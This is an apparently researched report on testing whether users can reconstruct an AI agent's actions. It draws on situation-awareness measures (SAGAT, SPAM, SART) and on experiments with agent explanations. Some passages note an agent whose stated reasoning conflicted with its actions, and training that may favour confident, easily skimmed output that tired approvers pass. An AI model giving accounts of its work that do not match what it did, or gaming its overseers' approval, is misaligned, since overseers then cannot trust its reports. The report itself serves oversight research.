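# Testing whether users can reconstruct what an AI agent did

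## What it means to know what an agent did

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions instead of only writing a reply. After the user types a request in ordinary language, the agent takes an action, such as opening a page or running a command, reads the result and picks the next action. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that operate the same screens a person would, scrolling through pages and tapping buttons. Other agents edit files or call other programs directly. Either way, the actions have effects outside the conversation that remain after it ends, such as a placed order or an overwritten document.

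Suppose a freelancer asks an agent to collect the quarter's invoices in one folder, add them up and send the total to an accountant. The agent searches the disk, moves forty files, deletes one that looks like a duplicate, fills in a spreadsheet, sends the email and schedules the same job for next quarter. Everything from the request to the final result is one run. The record is whatever the software stored about the run, including the actions, their results, screenshots and the agent's own commentary. An explanation is anything shown to the user to make the run understandable, such as a three-line summary, a timeline or a stated reason for deleting the file. A summary can omit the deletion even though the record contains it. Some users have no record to open, because a product's designers choose whether it stores the history and lets users review it. Liang and colleagues call this design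 choice "retainability".

Records are also long. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what a conscientious supervisor would have to follow: the agent's reasoning text, the tools it selects and the inputs it passes to them, its plans, its exchanges with other modules and the content it produces. All of this arrives faster than anyone can properly review it. Our freelancer probably stopped watching after the second file. We can test whether the freelancer can say afterwards what happened, but "what happened" covers several things, and a person may know only some of them.

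### Three levels of awareness

Aviation research has a standard division of situation awareness into three levels. Endsley (2000) describes them in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, based on Endsley's 1988 definition. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of an environment within a span of time and space. Level 2 is comprehending what they mean. Level 3 is projecting their status into the near future.

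In the invoice example, level 1 is knowing that the agent moved forty files, deleted one, entered a total in the spreadsheet and sent an email. Level 2 is knowing what that means for the freelancer's goal. If the deleted file was a credit note for the same client and nearly the same amount as an invoice, the total is too high, and the run failed even though every step finished without an error. Level 3 is seeing that the accountant will then prepare a tax return from a wrong figure, and that the scheduled job may repeat the mistake next quarter.

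Applying the definition to a finished run stretches it a little, because Endsley had moving situations in mind, where the pilot anticipates what the aircraft will do next. Once a run is over, the agent has no next move to anticipate, so level 3 has to be about the consequences of what the agent left behind. Users find these consequences hard to see. Peng and Li (2026) interviewed people about one such agent for *What Did It Actually Do?*, and the interviewees struggled to explain what might remain on a computer after it had run, whatever their technical background.

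A person can have level 1 awareness without the other levels. One of Endsley's cases is the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The experienced crew wanted to fly to a beacon called Rozo and entered "R" into the flight management computer. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft banked left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice, then spent several minutes trying to work out what the automation was doing, which Endsley classes as a loss of level 2 awareness. They turned back toward Cali but kept descending. They knew their altitude and would have passed a quiz on the altimeter reading, but nothing indicated that they knew how close the terrain was.

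### Why supervisors lose track

The Cali crew were supervising a machine that did the steering. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already described the problem with this arrangement, mainly in industrial process plants. Operators who control a process by hand keep in mind the results of their earlier predictions and decisions, rather than raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build up, so some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who no longer control the process themselves don't build up this detailed knowledge.

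Watching an agent work is a poor way to know what it did. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Plants made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but this did not solve the problem because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Users can likewise click "approve" repeatedly without noticing what they are approving. Bainbridge also notes that if a computer decides by methods, or at a speed, that the operator cannot follow, an operator who disagrees with it cannot trace back through its decisions to find where the disagreement starts. A user going through an agent's record after a bad result is in much the same position.

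Endsley's talk attributes the loss of awareness to lapses in monitoring, including complacency, to changes in the feedback operators get, and to the shift from active to passive processing of information. A better display can restore missing feedback, but it is less clear that it can do much about passivity. In the experiments Endsley summarizes, which compared ten levels of automation, people recovered most slowly from an automation failure when the system had let them queue tasks in advance. Giving an agent a long job looks much like queuing tasks this way. Automating the execution of tasks improved performance under normal conditions, so the drawback appeared only when the automation failed.

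Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that agents also weaken the abilities that oversight needs, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to pursue a goal and monitor the agent at the same time. Requests for approval come so often that people stop reading them. Users who delegate work also get fewer chances to look for evidence, weigh alternatives or practice the underlying task, and they would need those skills to catch the agent's errors. Finally, if developers treat approvals from tired people as a sign of success, training may favor agents whose output is confident and easy to skim.

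The evidence for these steps is uneven. Four decades of research document the loss of awareness during supervision. For lasting decline among agent users, Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reports, work with developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this work followed the same people through months of supervising agents, and Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility. Questions after a single run can show that the user lost track of that run, but only repeated testing of the same people could show a lasting decline in ability.

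Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, two of which bear on testing. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to have authorized, and keeping up with a plan while it executes is far more work. The second objection is that better logs and explanations will fix the problem. They partly agree, but point out that users rarely engage with every detail of an explanation, that explanations can be wrong, and that a plausible one can anchor the reader's judgment. These are good reasons not to assume that an explanation helps, but finding out which explanations do help takes measurement.

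### Four abilities that studies mix

Liang and colleagues found that people lost track of what an agent did even while watching it closely. Fourteen employees of a large technology company each spent half an hour designing an agent for a popular coffee chain's website and testing it on the live site, using a real account with payment details attached. Many missed quick, subtle actions, and seven of the fourteen could not accurately recall what the agent had done. One was surprised to find four items in the cart instead of one on the way to checkout. Another, who had left the on-page previews of the agent's actions off, did not notice the agent adding four croissants.

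In the most instructive failure, a participant had the record open in a debugging view that included the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the page that the agent receives as input. The participant mistook this text for the agent's reasoning and so gave a wrong account of the agent's earlier actions.

Seven out of fourteen should not be read as a rate, because the researchers were studying design tools rather than memory and did not score each participant's account against a checked list of actions. Some participants had also chosen to hide information from themselves. But the participants were all technology workers who used generative AI at least weekly, so there is little reason to expect the general public to do better.

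The incidents in the study also show failures of different abilities. Missing the croissants is a failure to recount the run, which means saying what the agent did and in what order. A good record is enough to check whether such an account is right.

A user may know which steps an agent took without knowing why it took them. One participant had set the agent to display only the names of its actions, then asked it for items with oat milk and watched it go through the menu categories one page at a time. The participant could see the steps but could not work out the strategy, and so could not tell whether the agent was working properly. An agent's reasoning text can also conflict with its actions. When another participant asked for a large latte, the agent added a medium one, although its reasoning text gave the size as large. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such text may not reflect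 what drove an agent's actions. Anyone designing a test with "why" questions therefore has to decide in advance whether the correct answer is the reason written in the record or the one that the evidence supports.

The latte example also shows that judging the result can be independent of both. A person can see the wrong size in the cart without remembering a single click, while the freelancer could recite every file operation and still believe that the total was right. Researchers use the term "validation success" for a correct judgment of whether the agent completed the task as required. Peng and Li cite a study of AI-assisted data analysis in which people often reconstructed what the AI had done before deciding whether the result was correct. This does not show that people who reconstruct more accurately also judge better.

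Then there is predicting what an agent would do in a situation the user has not seen. This is the ability most easily confused with recounting, because researchers use the word "reconstruct" for both. In Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, the thing to reconstruct is the agent's policy, the rule that assigns an action to every state the agent might face. A summary there is a small set T of k examples, each pairing a state with the action the agent takes in it. The aim is to choose T so as to maximize

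ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

where π* is the agent's real policy, M is a model of how people generalize from examples, π̂(T, M) is the policy that such a person would infer from the summary, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

Lage and colleagues tested such summaries on 147 people recruited online. Some saw an agent that chose between drug treatments for simulated HIV patients, with the medical names disguised, and the others saw an agent that moved around a grid of colored tiles. With the summary still on the screen, each participant predicted the agent's actions in nine new states. In the HIV task, average accuracy was 0.45 with one type of summary and 0.33 with the other, compared with 0.25 for guessing. In the grid task, it was 0.38 and 0.37, compared with 0.20 for guessing. Participants could have recounted the displayed actions perfectly by reading them off the screen, but they still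 got most of the predictions wrong.

In the grid task, participants whose descriptions suggested that they had inferred the agent's goal had an average prediction score of 0.66, while those who matched new states to similar examples averaged 0.27. The groups were small, 20 and 11 people, and Lage and colleagues formed them afterwards from the participants' own descriptions, so the gap is suggestive at most. It fits the idea that someone can understand an agent's goal well enough to predict its actions while remembering few of its individual steps. A high prediction score is therefore no evidence that a user knows what the agent did in a particular run.

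This report uses "retained situation awareness" to mean what a user still knows about a run and its consequences once the run is over and the record is closed. It applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to something that has already happened. It includes the run's future consequences, but not what the agent would do with a different request. The established techniques, SAGAT and SPAM, both test people during a task, SAGAT by freezing a simulation and hiding its displays, and SPAM by asking questions while the work continues. Retained situation awareness is not a standardized measure, and has no fixed set of questions, agreed delay before asking them or published norms. Scores from two studies that used different questions and delays would therefore not be comparable.

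## How situation awareness is measured

People often explain an accident by saying that the operator had lost situation awareness, and then point to the accident as proof of the loss. Charles Billings of Ohio State University warned against this circular reasoning at a conference whose papers were published in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995). Researchers can avoid it by measuring what the operator knew independently of the outcome. The same applies when a user misses an agent's mistake, because the miss alone isn't enough to tell whether the user failed to see the step, misunderstood it, or understood it and didn't care.

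### SAGAT, step by step

SAGAT puts factual questions to operators in the middle of a task. Endsley developed it in the late 1980s, and researchers first used it mostly in fighter aircraft simulations. Most of the work is preparation, which begins with a goal-directed task analysis (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023, *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*). An analyst interviews experts about the goals of the job, the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision depends on. For example, one goal of an air traffic controller is to keep aircraft from colliding, which requires knowing where each aircraft is (level 1), where its pilot intends to go and how the weather affects that (level 2), and whether its course will cross another's (level 3).

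The same analysis would work for the freelancer with the invoices. To send a correct total, the freelancer has to decide whether to trust the spreadsheet. That decision requires knowing which files the agent counted, whether any was a credit note, and what the accountant will do with the figure.

The researcher then turns these requirements into questions. *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Decision Making* (Gonzalez and Wimisberg, 2007) lists all 18 questions written for a computer simulation in which the player opens and shuts pumps to move water through 23 tanks before a series of deadlines. Eight test perception, for example by asking the player to click on every tank that has water in it. Five test comprehension, for example by asking the player to click on the tanks that no longer matter. The other five ask for projections, such as how many gallons the player will have missed by the end.

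Collier and Follesø, whose paper is also in Garland and Endsley, adapted SAGAT for nuclear control rooms and called the result SACRI. They asked about trends instead of exact values. For example, an operator says whether the water level in the pressurizer has recently risen, fallen or stayed the same, how it now compares with normal, and how it will change over the next few minutes. SACRI has 105 questions, three for each of 35 such quantities.

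Before the real trials, participants practice on three to five freezes. In each freeze, the simulation stops at a random moment, the displays go blank, and participants answer as many questions as they can before the simulation resumes, typically within two minutes. They may not talk to one another, and anyone unsure of an answer should guess. Endsley recommends telling participants to attend to the task as usual and treat the questions as secondary. As a rule of thumb, Endsley allows no freeze in the first three to five minutes, while people are still building a picture of the situation, and keeps freezes at least a minute apart.

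The timing of freezes and the choice of questions must both be hard to predict. In earlier studies where freezes coincided with particular events, participants worked out the pattern and prepared. Participants can also shift their attention toward whatever they expect to be asked about, so a gain on one topic may be offset by a loss on another. Endsley recommends drawing the questions at random from the full set at every freeze, even when the researcher cares about only a few of them.

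Researchers score answers by comparing them with the true state of the situation at the moment of the freeze. The simulator logs the values at that moment, and an expert with access to all the information answers any questions that can't be scored from the log. An answer counts as correct if it falls within a tolerance band, for example within 10 miles per hour of the aircraft's real ground speed. Questions that a participant saw but left blank count as wrong, and questions that never came up are left out of the score.

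A plain percentage of correct answers has a weakness when the questions ask whether something changed, because a person who reports changes everywhere will catch all the real ones. Collier and Follesø therefore borrowed a measure from signal detection theory. If H is the share of real changes that the operator reports, and F is the share of unchanged quantities that the operator wrongly reports as changed, then for H ≥ F the standard formula is

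A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

A score of 0.5 is chance performance and 1 is perfect. An operator who catches 80% of the changes with a 20% false-alarm rate scores 0.88, while one who also catches 80% but has a 60% false-alarm rate scores 0.69.

An early study using SACRI suggests that showing users more information may sometimes reduce their situation awareness. Collier and Follesø tested six members of a research staff, sometimes stopping a text list of alarms from updating while a graphical overview of the alarms stayed live. The three more qualified people scored 0.81 on average with the list frozen and 0.62 just after it resumed updating. Collier and Follesø had not expected this, and suggested that two live displays gave these people too much to take in. This was one of four comparisons on very few people, and restarting the list had no clear effect in the other three comparisons.

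### Does SAGAT test awareness or memory?

Critics of SAGAT argue that stopping the task may change how people perform it, and that hiding the displays makes SAGAT a test of memory rather than awareness. A pilot who can read the fuel gauge at a glance does not need to remember the number, but scores lower on SAGAT for not knowing it.

Endsley answered the first complaint with an experiment in which six former fighter pilots flew 90 simulated missions against four computer-controlled aircraft. In a third of the missions, the pilots knew they would not be stopped. In the rest, they had been told that a stop was possible, and half of those missions were stopped for two minutes. The number of enemy aircraft shot down and the number of times the pilots died did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = .86 and p = .22). The pilots also said they had not prepared for the questions.

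This is reasonable evidence that freezes don't seriously harm performance, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. Pilots died slightly more often when they expected a freeze that never came. The analysis also treated the 90 missions as independent, so differences between the six pilots counted as noise and made a real effect harder to detect. Kills and losses are also coarse measures. For example, a question about fuel could prompt a pilot to check the gauge after the restart without changing either.

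In response to the objection about memory, Endsley says researchers could collect answers for five or six minutes into a freeze without signs of decay. This addresses forgetting during the questions, but not the case of a pilot who never memorized the fuel reading because the gauge was always in view.

Gonzalez and Wimisberg tested how hiding the display affects the scores. Thirty-six volunteers ran the water simulation 18 times over three days, with two pauses for questions in each run. The display went blank during the pauses for 17 of them and stayed visible for the other 19. Overall, people answered 39% of the questions correctly with the display hidden and 57% with it visible, but the gap depended heavily on the kind of question.

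| Level of question | Display visible | Display hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 75% | 42% |
| Comprehension | 43% | 33% |
| Projection | 46% | 44% |

The memory objection looks strong for questions about what is on the screen but weak for questions about what will happen next. People who could see everything still got more than half of the comprehension questions wrong, because the answers were not displayed anywhere.

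Gonzalez and Wimisberg also tested everyone's working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while working with it. Participants judged whether rotated letters were mirror images while remembering which way each letter pointed. Scores predicted the answers of the group with the hidden display but not those of the group with the visible one, as the critics would expect. But a direct statistical test found no significant difference in this relationship between the groups. That test was weak because the predictors overlapped strongly, so the question remains open.

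Only the group with the hidden display improved over the 18 runs. The water arrived on the same schedule every time, so they could use what they had learned from earlier runs to fill gaps in what they had seen. SAGAT permits this, and Endsley encourages guessing because operators rely on such expectations in their work. Guessing is a bigger problem in a test about an agent, because anyone who has shopped online can correctly guess that the agent opened the checkout page without having watched it.

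### SPAM and the case for leaving the display on

The psychologist Francis Durso and colleagues took the opposite approach with SPAM, leaving the displays visible and timing the answers. As Green and colleagues describe it, a signal alerts the operator to a waiting question. The operator accepts the question when the work allows and answers it while continuing the task. The score is how long the operator takes to answer correctly. Someone who has the answer in mind replies at once, someone who knows where to find it needs a glance, and someone who has lost track has to search.

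Response time also depends on factors that have little to do with situation awareness. People answer faster if they read quickly, know the screen layout well, or don't double-check their answers. Because operators accept SPAM's questions at quiet moments, the method may also be a poor measure of what they know when they are busiest. SAGAT freezes the task at random, so its questions can come at busy moments too.

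In Garland and Endsley, Durso and colleagues described an early comparison of the two approaches. An expert, an intermediate and a novice chess player watched four games that a computer had played against itself. They thought aloud during one game, had their eyes tracked during another, answered questions with the board visible during the third, and answered questions with the board removed during the fourth. After every game they also recalled what they could. Throughout, they moved a joystick to signal whether a piece was about to be captured. The expert anticipated captures an average of 47 seconds ahead, the intermediate 19 seconds and the novice 13.

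On this joystick task, the three skill levels could all be told apart only in the game with questions and a visible board. Durso and colleagues took this as a hint that it is better to keep the situation in view, although the statistical test showed no effect of the method. The evidence is weak because there was only one player at each level and each method was used with a different game, so a game that happened to separate the players well would have produced the same pattern. The setup is still relevant here because the players watched moves they had not chosen, much as people watch an agent.

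SPAM rests on Durso's view that an operator who knows where to find a fact is aware of it in the sense that matters for the job, even if they cannot recite it. Good operators may deliberately rely on the display for details and save their memory for other things. Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their collaborators go further with the theory of distributed situation awareness, which treats awareness as a property of the whole system of people and equipment. In this theory, nobody needs the complete picture. Each person knows what their own job requires, instruments and documents hold other information, and the system works if the right information reaches whoever needs it in time.

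When the theory is applied to agents, part of the awareness is in the agent's record. The record lists all forty files that the agent moved, and it would be unreasonable to expect the freelancer to memorize their names. The freelancer needs to know that the list exists, and how and when to open it. A test that requires recalling the file names without the record would lower the freelancer's score for sensibly relying on it.

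The distributed view of situation awareness assumes that people know when to consult a record. They need something to prompt them, and the prompt usually has to come from what they already know. A freelancer who has no idea that the agent deleted a file has no reason to search for deletions, however well the record lists them. A test question about deletions supplies that prompt, so a test that lets users consult the record can make such a user look more capable than they would be alone. The distributed view also assumes that the record exists and is accurate, and some products keep none.

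Whether to leave the record open therefore depends on what the researcher wants to learn. With the record open, the test measures whether users can find something out once they know to ask, and the response time shows how much work it takes. With the record closed, it measures what users would already know when talking to the accountant or deciding whether to check anything at all. A researcher can run both tests in one session by asking the closed-record questions first, since reading the record would give away the answers.

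### Ratings, observers and body signals

It is much cheaper to ask people how aware they were. The best-known questionnaire for this is SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, which collects ratings of the person's understanding of the situation (U), the demand it placed on their attention (D) and the attention they had to supply (S). The usual formula combines them as

SART = U − (D − S)

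Suppose two users both rate their understanding at 5 and their available attention at 4. One watched a frantic run and rates the demand at 6, while the other watched a slow run and rates it at 3. SART subtracts demand from the sum of the other two ratings, so the first user scores 3 and the second scores 6, although both report the same understanding. The frequent criticism that SART mostly measures mental workload follows from this subtraction.

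People also cannot report what they don't know they missed, and no formula for self-ratings can fix this. In the study by Liang and colleagues, the participant who never noticed the agent adding four croissants could have honestly given a high rating. Self-ratings therefore measure perceived understanding, which mixes awareness with confidence. Green and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Endsley suggesting that SART ratings don't predict scores on factual questions. They also warn that answers to a questionnaire filled in after a long mission depend on what people remember of their state of mind during it. Someone who has just learned that the mission succeeded may well remember having understood what was happening.

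An outside observer can rate the operator instead. With one such scale, SABARS, observers rated infantry platoon leaders on behaviors that experts associate with awareness. There is some evidence that these ratings agree with the results of factual questions and predict performance. However, observers see only behavior and have to infer the knowledge behind it. They have plenty to rate when a platoon leader gives orders and asks for reports, but almost nothing when a user sits silently in front of a working agent, whether or not the user is following closely.

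Physiological measures, such as eye movements and heart activity, can be recorded continuously without interrupting anyone. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, reviewed how well they track the direct measures. According to Green and colleagues, the review indicates that eye tracking and cardiovascular measures can help to assess awareness, but need more research before anyone can recommend them. An eye tracker records where a person looked, but people can look at things without taking them in, as Bainbridge's plant operators did when they wrote down numbers without noticing them. A racing heart may reflect effort or worry as easily as understanding. The choice of direct measure for comparison also matters, because a body signal that agrees with SART may simply be another measure of workload.

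### How far to trust the scores

Salmon et al., in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, compared three of these methods on a planning task: questions asked while the task was frozen, ratings after the trial and an interview-based method. Scores would tend to correlate if the methods measured the same thing, but no two correlated significantly. Only the freeze questions correlated with how well people did the task, and Salmon et al. concluded that the methods were in effect measuring different things. The finding for the freeze questions carries some extra weight because Salmon is a leading advocate of distributed awareness, the theory that least supports freezing a task and questioning one person.

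The most extensive comparison of SAGAT and SPAM is Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies. Because Endsley invented SAGAT, a second analysis is a useful check. Green and colleagues cite both the 2021 meta-analysis and another from 2022, and report that the two techniques are reliable and predict performance to a similar extent. Predictive power therefore gives researchers no clear reason to prefer hiding the display, as SAGAT does, or leaving it visible, as SPAM does.

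*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Green and colleagues describe the link as probabilistic. Good awareness makes a good decision more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and an operator can also do well by luck or routine. A moderate association across many people is enough to compare two displays, but it is a poor basis for concluding that a particular user will catch a particular error.

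The evidence for other techniques is weaker. In health care, for example, a systematic review of 25 studies covered 15 instruments for measuring the situation awareness of clinical staff. It found no high-quality evidence that any of them gives consistent results and measures what it is supposed to. SAGAT is well tested, but evidence that it works with one set of questions doesn't show that it works with another. Questions written for a fighter pilot don't apply to an agent that files invoices, so someone has to repeat the goal analysis for each kind of task and then check that the new questions work.

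### Asking after the run instead of during it

Asking the questions at the end of a run removes the complaint about interruption and gives the researcher time to ask far more than fits into a two-minute freeze. But several features that made SAGAT trustworthy depended on the freeze.

The most obvious difference is the time between event and question. SAGAT asks about the present moment, and answers remain reliable for five or six minutes, which is long enough for a freeze. An agent, however, may finish an hour after its first action. SAGAT's designers tried to keep forgetting out of the scores, but here the test should count it, because a user who has forgotten a deletion by the end of the run is no better able to undo it than one who never saw it. The score alone does not show whether the user forgot the deletion or never saw it. If a researcher needs to know, for instance to decide whether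 to change the live display or the final summary, at least some participants also need to be questioned during the run.

The questions also change, because the user has to say what happened during the run and in what order, whereas a freeze tests knowledge of a single state, such as which tanks hold water now. Among the established instruments, SACRI's questions about the recent past are the closest to this. In the study with six research staff, scores on those questions did not correlate significantly with scores on questions about the present or the future. Collier and Follesø interpreted this as a sign that the time frames measure separate components of awareness. Six people are too few to rule out a connection, but the result is a reason not to assume that someone who follows a run well from moment to moment will be able to recount it later.

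People can also fill gaps in their memory of a sequence from habit. Bolstad and Hess, writing in Garland and Endsley about older operators, noted that they can have difficulty telling what happened from what they inferred from general knowledge. They suggested that experts might be especially prone to this because experts have so many models of typical situations. An experienced agent user may similarly "remember" a confirmation step that the agent usually takes but skipped this time. Questions about unusual steps, or about usual steps that were missing, distinguish memory from habit better than questions about what any agent would have done.

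Users' answers can be scored against everything that happened or only against what they could have known. Billings, drawing on a paper by Richard Pew, distinguished ideal awareness, which matches the real situation perfectly, from attainable awareness, the best that a perfect observer could reach with the information available. If an agent deleted a file and neither the display nor the explanation included it, no user could have known. The user would fail if scored against everything the agent did, but may have done perfectly given the information available, in which case the fault lies with the product. The two standards also differ during a freeze, but the gap can grow large after a run, since an agent may have taken hundreds of actions that the user had no way of seeing.

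Most people who have taken SAGAT were flying or controlling something at the time. In 1993 Sheehy and colleagues tried a variant for nuclear plants in which people who had not taken part in the events watched videotapes of a control room that were paused for questions. Endsley thought this might yield useful data but pointed out that nobody knew how passive viewers' awareness compares with that of people doing the task. Users of agents fall between these two groups because they set the goal and may approve a few steps but watch the rest, so SAGAT's track record with pilots applies to them only in part.

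Finally, participants who have answered questions about one run will expect them after the next and watch it with those questions in mind. Drawing from a broad set of questions only partly prevents this. Testing only once per run also yields less data. Endsley found 30 to 60 answers to each question adequate for each design being compared, when the same people were tested under every design. One of Endsley's experiments froze a 15-minute trial up to three times to ask questions. With one test after each run, collecting 30 answers to a question takes 30 complete runs for each version of the explanation.

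## Experiments on explanations and situation awareness

Researchers tested whether explanations help people keep track of an automated agent well before language models could do tasks such as filing invoices. Most of their agents were simple. One gathered wood and stone in a video game, another suggested detours for a military convoy, and a third aimed at incoming missiles. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much people understand of a current agent's long run. But the researchers controlled what each person saw, so the experiments can show whether an explanation had an effect.

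### Two frameworks for what to explain

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which applies Endsley's three levels to the information an agent's display should offer. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), by Wright, Chen and colleagues, explains that level 1 is what the agent is trying to do, level 2 is why, and level 3 is what it expects to happen, including how likely it is to succeed. In the invoice example, a SAT display would show that the agent is collecting invoices, that it plans to delete a file because the file looks like a duplicate, and that it expects a correct total but is unsure about that file. A supervisor who knows this should be better able to judge when to rely on the agent.

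*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) starts from what the user needs to know, whereas SAT starts from what the agent could reveal. Level 1 of SAFE-AI covers what the system did or is doing. Level 2 covers why it did so and what that means for its goals (SAT puts goals at level 1). Level 3 covers what the system will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would have to change to get a different outcome. This level is broader than SAT's level 3 and includes the kind of prediction that Lage and colleagues tested, which retained situation awareness does not cover.

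The same information can also belong to different levels at different times. Sanneman and Shah classify a plan as level 3 if the agent is still carrying it out, because the user can see from it what comes next, but as level 1 if it is just the output of a planning program. By the same logic, a list of the invoice agent's steps would be level 3 before the run and level 1 afterwards.

To build a test, the researcher carries out the same goal analysis as for SAGAT, but keeps only the needs that concern the AI's behavior. The resulting list specifies what the explanation should contain and also supplies the questions. For the freelancer, who has to decide whether to trust the total, it might produce these:

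- Which file did the agent delete? (level 1)
- Why did it delete that file? (level 2)
- What will the scheduled job do with a similar credit note next quarter? (level 3)

The accountant, who has to decide whether the figure can go into a tax return, would need a different list for the same run.

Sanneman and Shah illustrate the method with an invented mission in which a rover looks for water on another planet. An engineer monitors the rover's health and a scientist its science activities. During a freeze, the engineer might have to say how charged the battery is (level 1), how much power the trip to the next site takes (level 2), and whether the battery will last for the trip and the work there (level 3). These are sensible questions for an engineer, but SAFE-AI defines level 2 as understanding why the system did something, and the level 2 question doesn't test that. It therefore helps to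 check questions written from the framework against its definitions.

Both frameworks classify information, but a display can offer level 2 information to someone who never reads it or doesn't understand it. Sanneman and Shah cite earlier experiments by Chen's group in which people who used more transparent displays did better on comprehension and prediction questions. They also warn that explanations can add to workload if they contain too much at once or arrive too often. The experiments below test how far the benefit of transparency extends.

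### A robot teammate in Minecraft

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) programmed a robot teammate for Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and build things from blocks. The robot chopped wood, mined stone and made tools while a human player built a house. A decision tree with four endings picked the robot's next action, using facts such as how much wood was in a shared chest. A second tree inferred what the human was doing.

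In the first of two studies, 48 people watched three episodes of play, each about ten minutes long. They could always see the game from both the human's and the robot's point of view. One episode had no explanation, another had short status phrases such as "Chop Birch Wood", and the third showed both decision trees with the active branches highlighted. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted the episode for a SAGAT test with three multiple-choice questions at each level.

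At level 1, viewers answered questions such as how many pieces of stone were in the chest. At level 2, they judged statements as true or false, for example that the robot could make an axe under its current strategy, or that it took the amount of wood in the chest into account. At level 3, they said what the robot would do next if the human carried on as before, or what conditions would make it mine cobblestone.

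Explanations made no significant difference at level 1, presumably because viewers could already see what the robot was doing. At level 2, viewers scored higher with the status phrases than with no explanation, and higher still with the trees. At level 3, they scored significantly higher with the trees than with no explanation. The reported statistics imply moderate effects. At level 2, Kendall's W is about 0.36, on a scale from 0 (no consistent difference between conditions) to 1 (a perfectly consistent difference). At level 3, the type of explanation accounts for about 8% of the variation that remains after removing stable differences between viewers.

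The level 2 result is less impressive because of the questions used. A tree that lists the amount of wood in the chest as a condition gives away whether the robot considers it. Viewers without the tree had to infer the answer from the robot's behavior or guess, with an even chance of being right. So the study shows that people took in the explanation's contents and remembered them briefly. That isn't trivial, since many users ignore explanations, but if a test for the freelancer were built the same way, its questions would mostly be about sentences in the agent's own summary.

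The second study tested whether explanations helped people work with the robot. Thirty players, all with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, built the house three times, once with each type of explanation. They believed they had three different teammates, but the robot ran the same program every time. Paleja and colleagues had timed each player building the house alone, and used these times to divide the players into 17 experts and 13 novices.

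Novices finished significantly faster with the status phrases than with either no explanation or the decision trees. The trees gave them no benefit over no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. They also built faster when they saw only the robot's own tree than when they also saw the one for inferring the human's actions. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good enough idea of what the robot would do, so reading about it took more time than it saved.

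This is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. Paleja and colleagues asked no awareness questions in the second study, to avoid interrupting the work, and relied on the first study for each explanation's effect on awareness. Those results may not carry over, because viewers who only have to watch can study a decision tree more closely than someone laying blocks against the clock. The proposed reason for the slowdown is extra mental effort, but the players' workload ratings didn't differ significantly between explanations. The groups were also small, and the "novices" were the slower builders among people who knew the game.

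Expert and novice players together rated the robot with the decision trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one with no explanation. Yet the trees had not made novices faster, and explanations had slowed experts down.

### RoboLeader and the reasons for a detour

Wright and colleagues gave people a harder task, because their agent was often wrong. In the first of two experiments, 60 participants supervised three vehicles in a simulated city for three missions of about half an hour each. Six times per mission, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour, and participants should have rejected two of the six suggestions as wrong. Map icons and messages from a commander gave everyone enough information to decide without the agent. Meanwhile, participants had to watch camera feeds for threats.

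Twenty people saw only the recommendation. Another 20 also saw the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The last 20 saw the recommendation, the reason, and how many hours earlier the agent had received the report behind it. Wright and colleagues expected that this last detail might overload people, but added it to make them think about the quality of the information.

Participants received the awareness questions as messages from command while the mission continued, as in SPAM, but the researchers scored the answers for accuracy rather than speed. Each mission had six questions per level. Level 1 questions covered objects and people around the convoy, level 2 covered the reasons for the participant's own choices, and level 3 covered the convoy's future safety. The table gives the average scores, which could be negative.

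| What RoboLeader displayed | Wrong suggestions accepted (out of 6) | Level 1 score | Level 2 score | Level 3 score | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 1.35 | 11.40 | 1.90 | 58.55 |
| With the reason | 1.14 | 0.10 | 13.15 | 3.85 | 54.40 |
| With the reason and the report's age | 2.65 | 3.85 | 11.20 | 6.15 | 61.60 |

People who saw the reason accepted far fewer bad suggestions than those who saw only the recommendation (p = .001). Adding the report's age undid most of this gain (p = .016). Of the eight people who accepted all six bad suggestions, six had seen no reasons. Wright and colleagues think that the report's age made the situation seem ambiguous, so people deferred to the agent. But they tested only one kind of extra information, so they can't tell whether the effect came from having more to read or from this particular detail. An extra sentence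 of clear reasoning may do less harm than a timestamp that nobody has explained how to use.

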